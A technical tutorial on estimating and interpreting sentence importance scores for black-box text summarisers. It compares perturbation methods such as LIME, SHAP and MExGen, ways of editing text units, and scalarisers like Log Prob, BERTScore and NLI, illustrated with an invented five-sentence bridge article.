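# Perturbation-based attribution for black-box text summarisers: estimating and interpreting sentence importance scores

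## What sentence importance scores measure

Perturbation-based attribution methods find which parts of a text affect a model's output by editing the text, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. For a summariser, they can give each sentence of the document an importance score. People who rely on machine summaries of meetings or legal papers may want these scores to learn which passages influenced a summary, or whether the document influenced it at all.

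An extractive summary consists of spans, usually whole sentences, copied word for word from the source. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an abstractive summary as new sentences that paraphrase the source or combine parts of it. A reader can trace an extractive summary with a text search, though the search will not show which other sentences affected the choice. An abstractive summary cannot be traced this way, because its wording may match nothing in the source and one of its sentences may draw on several passages. This harder case is now common because large language models have made abstractive summaries very easy to produce.

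Many of these models run on their developers' servers, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface that accepts text and sends text back. Some attribution methods use a network's gradients (how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input) or its attention weights (the numbers that set how much each token, or word piece, draws on the others). An API user has access to neither. They are working with a black-box summariser, a model they can query but whose weights and internal states they can't see, so they can only vary the input.

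### The loop, on a five-sentence article

A short invented article will serve as the running example.

- (s1) "Mill Bridge carries about 9,000 cars a day."
- (s2) "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports."
- (s3) "The council said the bridge would stay shut until spring."
- (s4) "It was built in 1931."
- (s5) "Drivers should expect the closure to last until spring."

Suppose a summariser turns this into "Mill Bridge is shut until spring after cracks were found." That sentence is the target summary, the output the scores are meant to explain.

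The investigator first splits the article into units, here its five sentences, each of which will receive one score. The investigator then makes perturbations, which are copies of the article with one or more units removed, and sends each copy to the summariser. A function called a scalariser compares each response with the target summary and returns a single number. Finally, an estimation rule turns these numbers into a score for each unit.

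The simplest rule is leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time and scores it by the drop in the scalariser's value. The table gives invented answers and values, on a scale where 1 means the summary has not changed.

| Sentence removed | New summary | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | "A bridge is shut until spring after cracks were found." | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| s2 | "Mill Bridge is shut until spring." | 0.6 | 0.4 |
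| s3 | unchanged | 1.0 | 0 |
| s4 | unchanged | 1.0 | 0 |
| s5 | unchanged | 1.0 | 0 |

Sentence s3 scores zero even though it announces the closure, which is the main news, because s5 also gives the closure and its end date. The summariser can still write the same sentence if either s3 or s5 is removed, as long as the other remains.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same loop with a question-answering model. Its framework, MExGen, adapts older scoring methods to models that generate text. In the paper's diagram, the context is a passage about the singer Beyoncé, the question is where she was born, and the original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. A copy of the passage that keeps "Born and raised in Houston" yields the same answer and a value of 1.0. A copy that keeps only "Born in Houston"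 yields a shorter answer and a value of 0.4. Removing the whole phrase yields a response that the answer is not in the context, and a value of 0.01.

### LIME and SHAP

The loop was first used on classifiers, models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier, whatever its internal design, so that a person could decide whether to act on that prediction.

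LIME represents each word in a text as a one if it is present and a zero if it is absent. It makes copies of the text with random sets of words deleted, gets the classifier's probability for the label on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that uses a limited number of words, and the model's coefficients are the scores. The scores are local because the linear model only has to match the classifier's behaviour near this text.

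An example from the LIME paper shows why such scores are useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's scores highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had a fault that its accuracy did not reveal, but that a few dozen edited inputs could in principle expose without access to the model's internals.

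Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP a year later in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that LIME and five other attribution methods all represented a model's output as a baseline number plus a score for each feature present. They asked which scores of that form have three properties. The baseline and the scores should add up to the model's actual output on the full input. A feature absent from the input should score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score should not go down.

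Only the Shapley values meet these conditions. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change that adding it makes, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not in general produce these values. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces them if the edited copies are weighted differently.

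### Why a summariser needs something more

Both methods explain a function that returns one number. A classifier supplies that number directly, such as the probability of "Atheism", which can be compared before and after an edit. A summariser returns a sentence, which may change after an edit. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, but there is no single label whose probability an investigator could follow. A scalariser therefore supplies a number to use in place of the class probability.

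Length is the other obstacle, mostly because it increases the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a small text classifier's prediction on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 edited copies of the text. Five thousand calls to a large language model would take much longer, since each call has to generate a summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that LIME takes thousands of samples by default, however few units there are, and they instead limit the number of samples to a small multiple of the number of units.

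Exact Shapley values take even more computation, because they need the model's output on every subset of the units. The Mill Bridge article has 32 subsets. The articles that Kuwahara and colleagues sampled from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard news collection, average 31 sentences. An article of that length has more than two billion subsets, so every practical Shapley method for documents is an approximation.

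Long inputs also make the result hard to interpret, because readers learn little from a list of several hundred word scores. This is one reason to score sentences first, and then score phrases or words only within the sentences that matter.

### Two kinds of access

LIME treats the classifier as a black box, but the classifier usually still returns a probability. A black-box summariser may return less information, and the scalarisers an investigator can use depend on how much it returns.

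With log-probability access, the model returns the probability it gives to each token of an output chosen by the investigator. The investigator can supply the article without s2, together with the target summary, and see how probable the words "after cracks were found" now are without having the model write anything new. With text-only access, the model writes a new summary of the edited article, and the investigator has to judge how close it is to the old one.

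An API that returns some log probabilities does not always offer log-probability access in this sense. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a list of the top few candidates at each position may omit the target summary's tokens, which may become very improbable after a heavy edit. For IBM's Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, they solved this by requesting a zero-length output along with the log probabilities of the input tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open-weight model, they could not obtain log probabilities reliably and used text instead.

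Commercial services seem inconsistent about returning log probabilities, though the only evidence is user posts. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that several GPT-5-series models return them when the reasoning setting is off, while others reject the request. On some models, also requesting the runner-up tokens caused server errors. Even successful calls gave probabilities for the tokens the model had just generated, which may differ from those of the target summary after an edit. A post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that the two models in its title returned no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had. It would be sensible to test a hosted model for this before planning a study on it, and the study will probably have to work from text alone.

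### Influence, salience and support

"Importance" is an unlucky word for what the loop measures, because it has two other common uses in work on summarisation.

The scores in the table measure influence, meaning how much this summariser's output for this article changes when a sentence is removed. In *ContextCite*, a LIME-like method that requires output probabilities, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) count a source sentence as relevant to a generated statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. When they had Llama-3-8B summarise news articles, few sentences per statement met this threshold, even in long articles.

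A sentence can influence the summary through an unexpected part of its content. The traffic figure in s1 does not appear in the target summary, but s1 still scores 0.2 because no other sentence contains the name "Mill Bridge". The score applies to the whole sentence and does not show which words produced it or how the model used them internally.

Salience is how much a sentence matters within the document, to some reader. Kuwahara and colleagues score salience. In one version, they prompt a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how important a sentence is given the whole document. In another, they turn the sentences into vectors and rate each by its similarity to the rest. Their extractive summary keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold. They set the threshold using 100 documents whose important sentences are labelled and conformal prediction, a statistical technique that bounds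 the error rate on new cases of the same kind. The user chooses what share of the important sentences a summary must keep and how often it may fall short of that share.

Scoring a new document does not use a finished summary, so these scores cannot describe how any particular summary was produced. They also depend on who labels the calibration documents. Kuwahara and colleagues give the example of notes from a hospital stay, where a doctor and an administrator may disagree about which details are important, and each can label the documents accordingly. A local historian might likewise rank s4 first in the Mill Bridge article, even though it has zero influence on the target summary.

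A sentence supports a claim if it is evidence for the claim or implies it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for supporting passages corroborative attribution and the search for causes of the output contributive attribution. Both terms come from earlier work. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) defines contributive attribution for training data, and ContextCite applies the idea to the text in the prompt. The 2023 paper also explains how the two kinds of attribution differ. If a different model had produced the same output, the supporting passages would be the same, but the causes might well be different.

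When the summariser misreads a sentence, that sentence can influence the summary without supporting it. Suppose the summariser had written "Mill Bridge has been shut since 1931." A search for support would find nothing in the article. But removing s4 would very likely change the statement, so s4 would get a high influence score, and a human checker would know where the error started. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the passages that caused it do not also support it. They found that showing a model the passages that caused its statements greatly improved its ability to verify them.

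The opposite mismatch, full support with little influence, is easier to overlook. It happens when another sentence states the same fact, as with s3 and s5, or when the model can supply the fact from its training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the second cause with four attribution methods, including ContextCite. They compared how each method ranked passages on a base model and on a version already fine-tuned on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, on a measure that reaches 1 for identical lists and gives most weight to the top places.

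Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because, by their definition, a passage that contributes to a correct answer should score high whether or not the model's weights contain the same knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that when a statement comes from the model's training, a good method should attribute it to no part of the context. They disagree largely about what the score should measure. Fine-tuning changes the model, and a passage may have less effect on the new model than on the old one, so a lower score can be correct if the score measures influence.

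The score would be badly misleading as a measure of evidence, and Trinh and colleagues are right to worry about systems that discard low-scoring passages. Pruning the Mill Bridge article by the scores in the table would remove both s3 and s5, and with them every mention of the closure.

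## Choosing the text units and how to edit them

Before sending any queries, the investigator has to decide how to divide the document and how to edit each piece. Both decisions affect the scores. For example, the score for s1 in the Mill Bridge article may change if the investigator replaces the sentence instead of deleting it.

### From paragraphs to tokens

Smaller units locate an effect more precisely but need more queries. Leave-one-out on the Mill Bridge article takes five edited copies if the units are sentences and forty if they are words.

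Paragraph scores show roughly where to look, which may be enough for a long report. If the input consists of paragraphs or separate documents, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use those as the top level. Scoring paragraphs can also reveal effects that sentence scores miss. If s3 and s5 were in the same paragraph of a longer article, deleting that paragraph would remove both mentions of the closure, and the summary would probably change. But the score would not show which of the paragraph's facts mattered.

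A sentence is usually the smallest unit that an investigator can delete while leaving the rest of the text grammatical. It is also easy to check, because it normally makes a complete statement. But it can contain several facts, as s1 does with the bridge's name and its traffic. Scoring phrases instead could separate these facts, though deleting a phrase is more likely to break the grammar. For example, deleting "about 9,000 cars a day" leaves "Mill Bridge carries".

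Single words often have too little effect to measure well. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one word at a time from the inputs of BERT-based classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 and 4.9 percentage points on two sets of short texts, but by only 1.1 points on passages averaging about 300 tokens. Most words in a long news article will probably score close to zero.

Tokens are even smaller, and many mean little to a reader. PartitionSHAP, a tool in the SHAP library for long inputs, groups neighbouring tokens into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead use units that follow the document's structure and grammar.

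Readers may not care much about the extra detail of phrase-level highlighting. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners two ways of highlighting an article. One coloured whole sentences, and the other coloured phrases within the few highest-scoring sentences and whole sentences elsewhere. They preferred the mixed display by 56.2% to 43.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

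### How MExGen finds phrases

MExGen uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to split text into sentences and words and parse each sentence into a dependency tree. The main verb is usually at the root, and every other word sits directly below the word it depends on. A word and everything below it form a subtree.

The phrase algorithm starts at the root and counts the tokens in each subtree directly below it, ignoring punctuation. (spaCy's tokens are roughly words.) A subtree of up to ten tokens becomes a phrase. If a subtree is longer, the algorithm repeats the procedure from that subtree's top word. Each top word becomes a phrase by itself.

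In the sentence "The council photographed the cracks that engineers found in two of the northern supports", the root is "photographed", and "The council" is short enough to be a phrase. The object has eleven tokens, so the algorithm splits it into "the", "cracks" and "that engineers found in two of the northern supports".

A second pass joins pieces that are too small to be useful. It puts basic noun phrases back together, such as "the cracks" in this example. It also attaches some single words to a neighbour, such as a preposition to its object, if the result stays within the ten-token limit. "Photographed" would probably join "The council". Joining pieces reduces the number of queries and gives the reader fewer fragments to interpret.

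### What to leave out of the scoring

Some parts of the input should not receive a score. MExGen excludes punctuation, line breaks, system prompts, labels such as "Context:" and chat-template markers. Deleting the instruction to summarise, for example, would change the task, so the resulting score would have little to do with the article.

For question answering, MExGen also excludes the question. For classification datasets that pair a document with a query, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, likewise never removed words from the query, because it usually determines how the model should process the document.

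Headlines and captions are harder to decide about, because an excluded unit stays in every edited copy and can hide the effect of others. Suppose the Mill Bridge article had the headline "Mill Bridge shut until spring". If the investigator excluded the headline, the summariser could always take the bridge's name from it, and s1 would probably score near zero. Scoring headlines as units would be safer, unless the investigator only wants to know what the body adds to them.

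### Refining from coarse to fine

MExGen scores larger units first and then splits only the most important ones, so it doesn't have to score every phrase. The following example applies this procedure to the Mill Bridge article.

1. Score every sentence. Leave-one-out gave 0.2 for s1, 0.4 for s2 and 0 for the others.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. The formula is 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1. It gives 0 for s1, 1 for s2 and −1 for the others.
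3. Select the units that reach a chosen threshold and are also among the *k* highest. With a threshold of 1/3 and *k* = 3, only s2 qualifies.
4. Split s2 into phrases, keep the other sentences whole and score this mixed set of units.

If s2 is split into "Engineers found" and "cracks in two of its supports", the second round has six units. Leave-one-out needs eleven edited copies over both rounds, compared with forty for scoring every word.

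Monteiro Paes and colleagues used these settings to explain DistilBART, a small summarisation model, when they scored sentences with leave-one-out. For larger models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, they dropped the threshold and split the top quarter of sentences. For question answering on short passages, they split only the top sentence, this time into words.

A threshold of 1/3 is stricter than it looks, because the algorithm splits a unit only if its score is at least two-thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. Sentence s1 is halfway, so the algorithm leaves it whole, and a reader would not learn that its effect came from the name "Mill Bridge". MExGen also lets users choose which units to split, and s1 would be a good choice.

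Rescaling also hides the absolute size of the scores. If every sentence had almost no effect, the largest score would still become 1, and the algorithm would split that sentence. Investigators should look at the raw scores before refining anything.

Redundant sentences such as s3 and s5 are harder to handle. Both have a rescaled score of −1, so the algorithm never splits them into smaller units. Starting from paragraphs would help only if s3 and s5 were in the same paragraph, and even then leave-one-out would give both of them zero again once the algorithm split that paragraph.

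### Four ways to edit a unit

Deletion is the simplest edit, and recent work still uses it. MExGen just drops the unit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) defines its target scores as the effects of single deletions from the full input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME that deletes sentences and joins the rest.

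When the investigator deletes s1, the Mill Bridge article opens with "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports", and "its" has no antecedent. The deletion removes the bridge's name and the traffic figure, but it also makes it unclear whose supports these are. The score of 0.2 for s1 may therefore combine the effects of lost content and broken text, which leave-one-out can't separate.

The investigator could replace the sentence with something else. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes two existing ways to do this. One uses end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. The other fills gaps with predictions from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, so that the input still resembles ordinary text.

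BERT has a special mask token for hidden words, but most models that write summaries were not trained with one. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoided masking for text-generating models because it led to degenerate outputs. An investigator with text-only access may also be unable to send special tokens, and would then have to type a visible placeholder.

A language model could also rewrite the passage so that it reads naturally without the deleted sentence. The table shows an invented example of each edit to s1.

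| Edit | New opening of the article | What the score compares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports." | An article with a sentence cut and nothing repaired |
| Placeholder | "[Sentence removed.] Engineers found cracks in two of its supports." | An article with a visible gap |
| Infilling | "The old bridge closed on Monday. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports." | An article with another plausible sentence in that place |
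| Rewriting | "Engineers found cracks in two of a bridge's supports." | An article whose writer did not have the information in s1 |

All four scores would measure the influence of s1, but each would compare the original article with a different alternative, so they could disagree without any of them being wrong.

Infilling and rewriting also have side effects. The infilled sentence adds the detail that the bridge closed on Monday, and if that detail appears in the new summary, it will affect the score. Rewriting changes s2 as well as s1, so the score cannot be attributed to s1 alone.

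### The out-of-distribution objection

The stray "its" is a mild case of a wider problem. Models learn from ordinary text, so an edited copy may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A common objection to perturbation methods is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input became strange.

Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model, because the model responded to the edited input and so the edit must have caused the drop. That is true of the edit as a whole, but an investigator may still want to know whether the missing name or the stray "its" caused the drop. A second edit can help to find out.

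Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's behaviour, and therefore the score, depends more on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of its weights.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the investigator replaces the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token alone, which the classifier could not have learned from its training data because the data contained no example of that input.

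They also compared five ways of removing the same random tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, taking out 20%, 50% or 80% of each text. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the best edit for RoBERTa on movie-review sentences. Averaging over replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best edit, perhaps because the replacements added misleading content.

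This ranking doesn't transfer easily to a black-box summariser, because the attention setting requires internal access and the mask token suits only certain models. Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to train the model on both normal texts and copies with most of their tokens missing. In their classifiers, this raised accuracy on edited inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. An API user usually cannot retrain the summariser this way, and a retrained copy would be a different model from the one that wrote the target summary.

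The objection is much weaker when the edit is small. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word did little harm, while deleting about half the words, as LIME usually does, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. An article that lacks one sentence is still close to ordinary news writing, so the objection is weak against leave-one-out on sentences and stronger against deleting phrases or removing many units at once.

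### LIME-LLM

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection in *LIME-LLM* by having a large language model fill the gaps. Their method hides a set of words, and the language model writes replacements without changing any other words. Each set produces one new text.

These restrictions are meant to fix a problem with an earlier method, LLiMe, which lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely. The paraphrase may change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the classifier.

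LIME-LLM makes 20 edited copies of each text. The replacements should preserve the classifier's original label in half of the copies and push the classifier towards a different label in the other half. For the second half, the method favours hiding words that already seem important, and its prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms, so that "terrible" becomes "great" rather than "poor". The scores then come from a linear model, as in LIME.

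Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 for each of three tasks. They measured how well the scores ranked the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets about 0.5.

| Method | How it edits | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletes words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
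| Partition SHAP | Deletes words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | Paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | Fills chosen gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME-LLM's large gains over LIME to fluent text, but deletion alone cannot explain LIME's poor results. Partition SHAP also deletes words, yet it stayed above chance on all three tasks, while LIME scored far below chance on two of them. LIME-LLM leads Partition SHAP by only about 0.05 on the grammar task.

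Agreement with annotators is also a doubtful test of influence. In three language models, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between agreement with human annotations and their own measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match the model's actual behaviour. LIME-LLM may have a further advantage on this test because it hides words that already look important, and annotators often mark the same words.

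Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested generative models or long documents. Their method would also need changes to explain a summariser, because a summary has no label to preserve or reverse. Asking the language model to replace s2 in a way that keeps the summary the same would decide the result in advance.

### When infilling helps

The evidence closest to summarisation is a short report by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who masked words and had BERT fill the gaps. They saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. They give no figures, but say their experience fits the mixed results of Pham and colleagues.

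Pham and colleagues studied a method that replaces one word at a time with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's responses. On measures that favoured neither kind of edit, they found no evidence that this worked better than deleting the word.

Replacing a word with BERT's prediction can hide the word's importance, because BERT often predicts the original word. When "hot" was masked in a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, BERT gave it a probability of 0.9997. The edited text was almost always the same as the original, so "hot" scored near zero however much the classifier relied on it. The score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer.

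The same could happen with whole sentences. A language model used to replace s2 might produce a sentence saying that inspectors had found damage to the bridge, based on the closure. The summary might then hardly change, and s2 would score lower than if it had been deleted, even though the summariser had taken the information about the cracks from s2.

Infilling did help in one study where the edits were large. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill all the gaps in LIME's edited copies, and the resulting scores were slightly but consistently better at finding words that a retrained classifier needed, though no closer to human annotations. The size of the edits may also explain why infilling didn't help in MExGen, which changes only a few units at a time.

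The type of edit can matter a great deal when it affects most of the text. Basu and Chakraborty ranked tokens by their attention scores from seven language models in four classification tasks. They kept the top 20% and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They checked how often the top tokens preserved the prediction better than randomly chosen ones.

For one Llama model, this happened 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the evidence counted as positive in 5 of 28 model-task combinations. Deletion tended to give higher figures on short texts, but for most models replacement gave higher figures on long film reviews.

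### Choosing an edit

Deletion is the best default for sentence scores because it changes one unit, needs no second model and usually leaves grammatical text. The investigator should then check whether any high-scoring sentence introduces a name or person that later sentences refer to.

One check for s1 is to replace the sentence with "A bridge carries cars." This gives "its" something to refer to but still removes the name and the traffic figure. If the scalariser's value stays at 0.8, the broken reference probably had little effect. If it rises to 0.9, about half of the original score may have come from the broken reference.

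A placeholder is appropriate when the question is about a document with visible redactions. Otherwise, it makes the text unusual for little benefit.

Infilling works better for phrases and words, or when many units must be removed at once. The language model should keep the surrounding text unchanged, as in LIME-LLM, and should not restate the missing fact. McAleese and Keane (2024) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* that language models wrote natural-sounding alternatives that often failed to change a classifier's output. With a summariser, a small effect might likewise mean that the replacement kept too much of the original meaning. Replacing a word with a deliberately different one also helps test abstraction.

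Investigators should rewrite the text when they want to remove a fact wherever it appears. Removing every mention of the closure from the Mill Bridge article would show whether the summariser depends on the article for that fact, which deleting s3 or s5 alone cannot show. The resulting score is for the fact, so investigators should not divide it between the two sentences.

Infilling and rewriting depend on a second model, which may make mistakes or add details. The investigator should therefore read a sample of the edited copies before trusting the scores, and keep all the copies so that others can check them.

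## Turning a changed summary into a number

After editing the article, the investigator has to choose a scalariser, and two scalarisers can rank the same sentences quite differently.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scalarisers. Log Prob needs access to log-probabilities and scores the fixed target summary under the edited article. The other five need only text and compare a newly written summary with the target. In *ICX360*, which describes a toolkit containing MExGen, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) call the setting with log-probabilities "dark-grey-box" and the text-only setting "truly black-box".

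### The probability of the target summary

Log Prob is the mean log probability of the target summary's tokens:

Log Prob(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the edited article, yₜ is the token at position t in the target summary, and the sum runs over all ℓ tokens. Each token's probability depends on the edited article and the target's earlier tokens, even if the summariser would now write something else. This is called teacher forcing. For a one-token output, the formula gives the log probability that researchers use to explain a classifier's label.

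Suppose the target summary is "Bridge shut until spring", each word is one token, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.223, −1.386 and −2.303, so the mean is −1.151. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "spring" to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean falls to −1.727. The leave-one-out score for that sentence is the drop, 0.576.

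Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log probabilities so that the length of the summary does not inflate the value. The LIME tool in Captum, another explanation library, adds them instead, which would make the drop in this example 2.303. Both methods rank the sentences in the same order for any one target summary, because the sum is ℓ times the mean. The choice matters only when comparing scores across summaries of different lengths.

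The choice to use logarithms matters more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that log probabilities tend to be closer to a linear function of the input than probabilities are, which suits methods such as LIME that fit a linear model. Leave-one-out ranks the sentences the same way whether it uses the mean log probability or its exponential, because it compares every value with the same starting value. Methods that average over many edits can rank the sentences differently depending on which of the two they use.

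Log Prob can register an effect even when the summary stays the same. In the first Mill Bridge table, s3, s4 and s5 all scored zero because deleting any one of them left the summary unchanged. But only s3 contains the word "shut". Deleting s3 would probably make "shut" less likely in the summary, even if it remained the most likely word, and s3 would then score above s4.

Part of that score would reflect wording. With s3 removed, the article still contains "closure", so the summariser may shift some probability from "shut" to "closed". Log Prob would count this shift as influence, although the news is still that the bridge has closed.

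Teacher forcing also affects where a drop appears. Without s1, the summariser has no source for the name "Mill Bridge", but "Bridge" is easy to guess once the investigator has supplied "Mill", so most of the drop will probably fall on "Mill".

### Comparing the summaries with embeddings

A text-only scalariser starts from two pieces of text. The simplest of the five, Sim, uses an embedding model to turn each summary into a vector and then takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

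Sim = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the vectors for the new summary and the target. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, which they do when the summary has not changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model. Because each summary becomes a single vector, the value cannot show which words changed.

BERTScore compares the summaries token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to compare machine-written sentences with human references, and in this setting the target summary serves as the reference. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences. The score then has three parts:

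- Recall matches each target token with the most similar token in the new summary and averages these similarities.
- Precision matches each token of the new summary with the most similar token in the target and averages in the same way.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When the new summary is "Mill Bridge is shut until spring", every word has an obvious match in the target, so precision should stay high. Recall should fall, because "cracks" in the target has no good match in the new summary. If the summariser had added a sentence about 1931 instead, recall should have stayed high and precision should have fallen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used F1, which mixes the two effects. An investigator can look at recall and precision individually to separate lost content from added content.

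An optional setting gives more weight to words that are rare in a set of reference texts. This could help with names and technical terms, which often carry a summary's main facts.

BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual values fall in a much narrower range. They therefore offer a rescaled version, (value − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for a million pairs of random sentences. Rescaling multiplies every leave-one-out score by the same factor, so it does not change the sentences' ranking. A drop of 0.05 may be large for BERTScore and small for Log Prob, so investigators should not compare raw scores from different scalarisers.

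### Using a second model's probabilities

BARTScore applies the Log Prob formula with two substitutions. The new summary takes the place of the edited article, and an auxiliary model takes the place of the summariser:

BARTScore = (1/ℓ) × Σ log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, new summary)

Here q is the auxiliary model's probability. The model should give the target a high probability when it is conditioned on a text with the same content. If the new summary does not mention cracks, for example, the probability of "cracks" should be low.

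Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) named *BARTScore* after BART, a model that reads one text and writes another. They describe several directions for the scoring. Scoring a generated text given its source document measures what they call faithfulness, scoring the generated text given a reference measures precision, and scoring the reference given the generated text measures recall. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their version "faithfulness", but it matches the recall formula when the target is treated as the reference.

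The direction affects which changes show up in the score. The auxiliary model has to produce any words missing from the new summary without a source for them, but it can leave out anything the new summary adds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used DistilBART, a summarisation model whose training involved leaving things out, so their BARTScore may barely change when a sentence is added.

SUMM, a closely related method, is Monteiro Paes and colleagues' reconstruction of a procedure they had to work out from the SHAP library's code. SHAP has a class that computes scores for output tokens, but when the model is only a function that returns text, SHAP requires a second model to approximate those scores. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* demonstrates this for a summariser. In SUMM, a summarisation model reads the new summary, and SUMM averages that model's log-odds for the target's tokens.

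Log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. For rare tokens, they behave much like log probabilities. If "spring" falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the four-token example, the mean log-odds drop by 0.599, compared with 0.576 for log probabilities. The two measures differ greatly for nearly certain tokens. When a token falls from 0.99 to 0.9, its log probability drops by only 0.095, but its log-odds drop by 2.398. SUMM can therefore be very sensitive to small drops in the probability of a nearly certain word.

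### Testing for entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis. The basic version of Log NLI takes the target as the premise and the new summary as the hypothesis, and returns the log-odds of entailment.

That direction alone would not detect the loss of s2. "Mill Bridge is shut until spring after cracks were found" entails "Mill Bridge is shut until spring", so the value should stay high even though the shorter summary omits the cracks. The reverse test should detect the omission, because the shorter summary does not entail that cracks were found.

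In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran both tests and combined them:

p = √(p(target entails new) × p(new entails target))

Log NLI = log(p / (1 − p))

A low probability in either direction lowers the value. The value should therefore fall when content is omitted or added, and stay high when the two summaries say the same thing in different words.

### What the scalarisers cost

The text-only scalarisers in MExGen run on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they usually need much less compute than the calls to the summariser. Sim used the least compute, and Log NLI used the most because it runs a large NLI model twice per comparison.

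If a service offers both kinds of access at similar prices, Log Prob may well be cheaper because it doesn't require generating new summaries.

In practice, the choice of scalariser usually depends on whether the model's log probabilities are accessible. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen with the log-probability scalariser to explain answers from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. IBM's toolkit tutorial, *MExGen for Summarization*, uses text-only scalarisers.

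### How far the scalarisers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored the same inputs with all six scalarisers and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the inputs. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

They explained DistilBART's summaries of news stories from XSUM, a dataset that pairs each story with a one-sentence summary. They also explained the answers that Flan-T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, gave to SQuAD questions about short Wikipedia passages. They estimated scores with C-LIME and L-SHAP, MExGen's versions of LIME and Shapley values.

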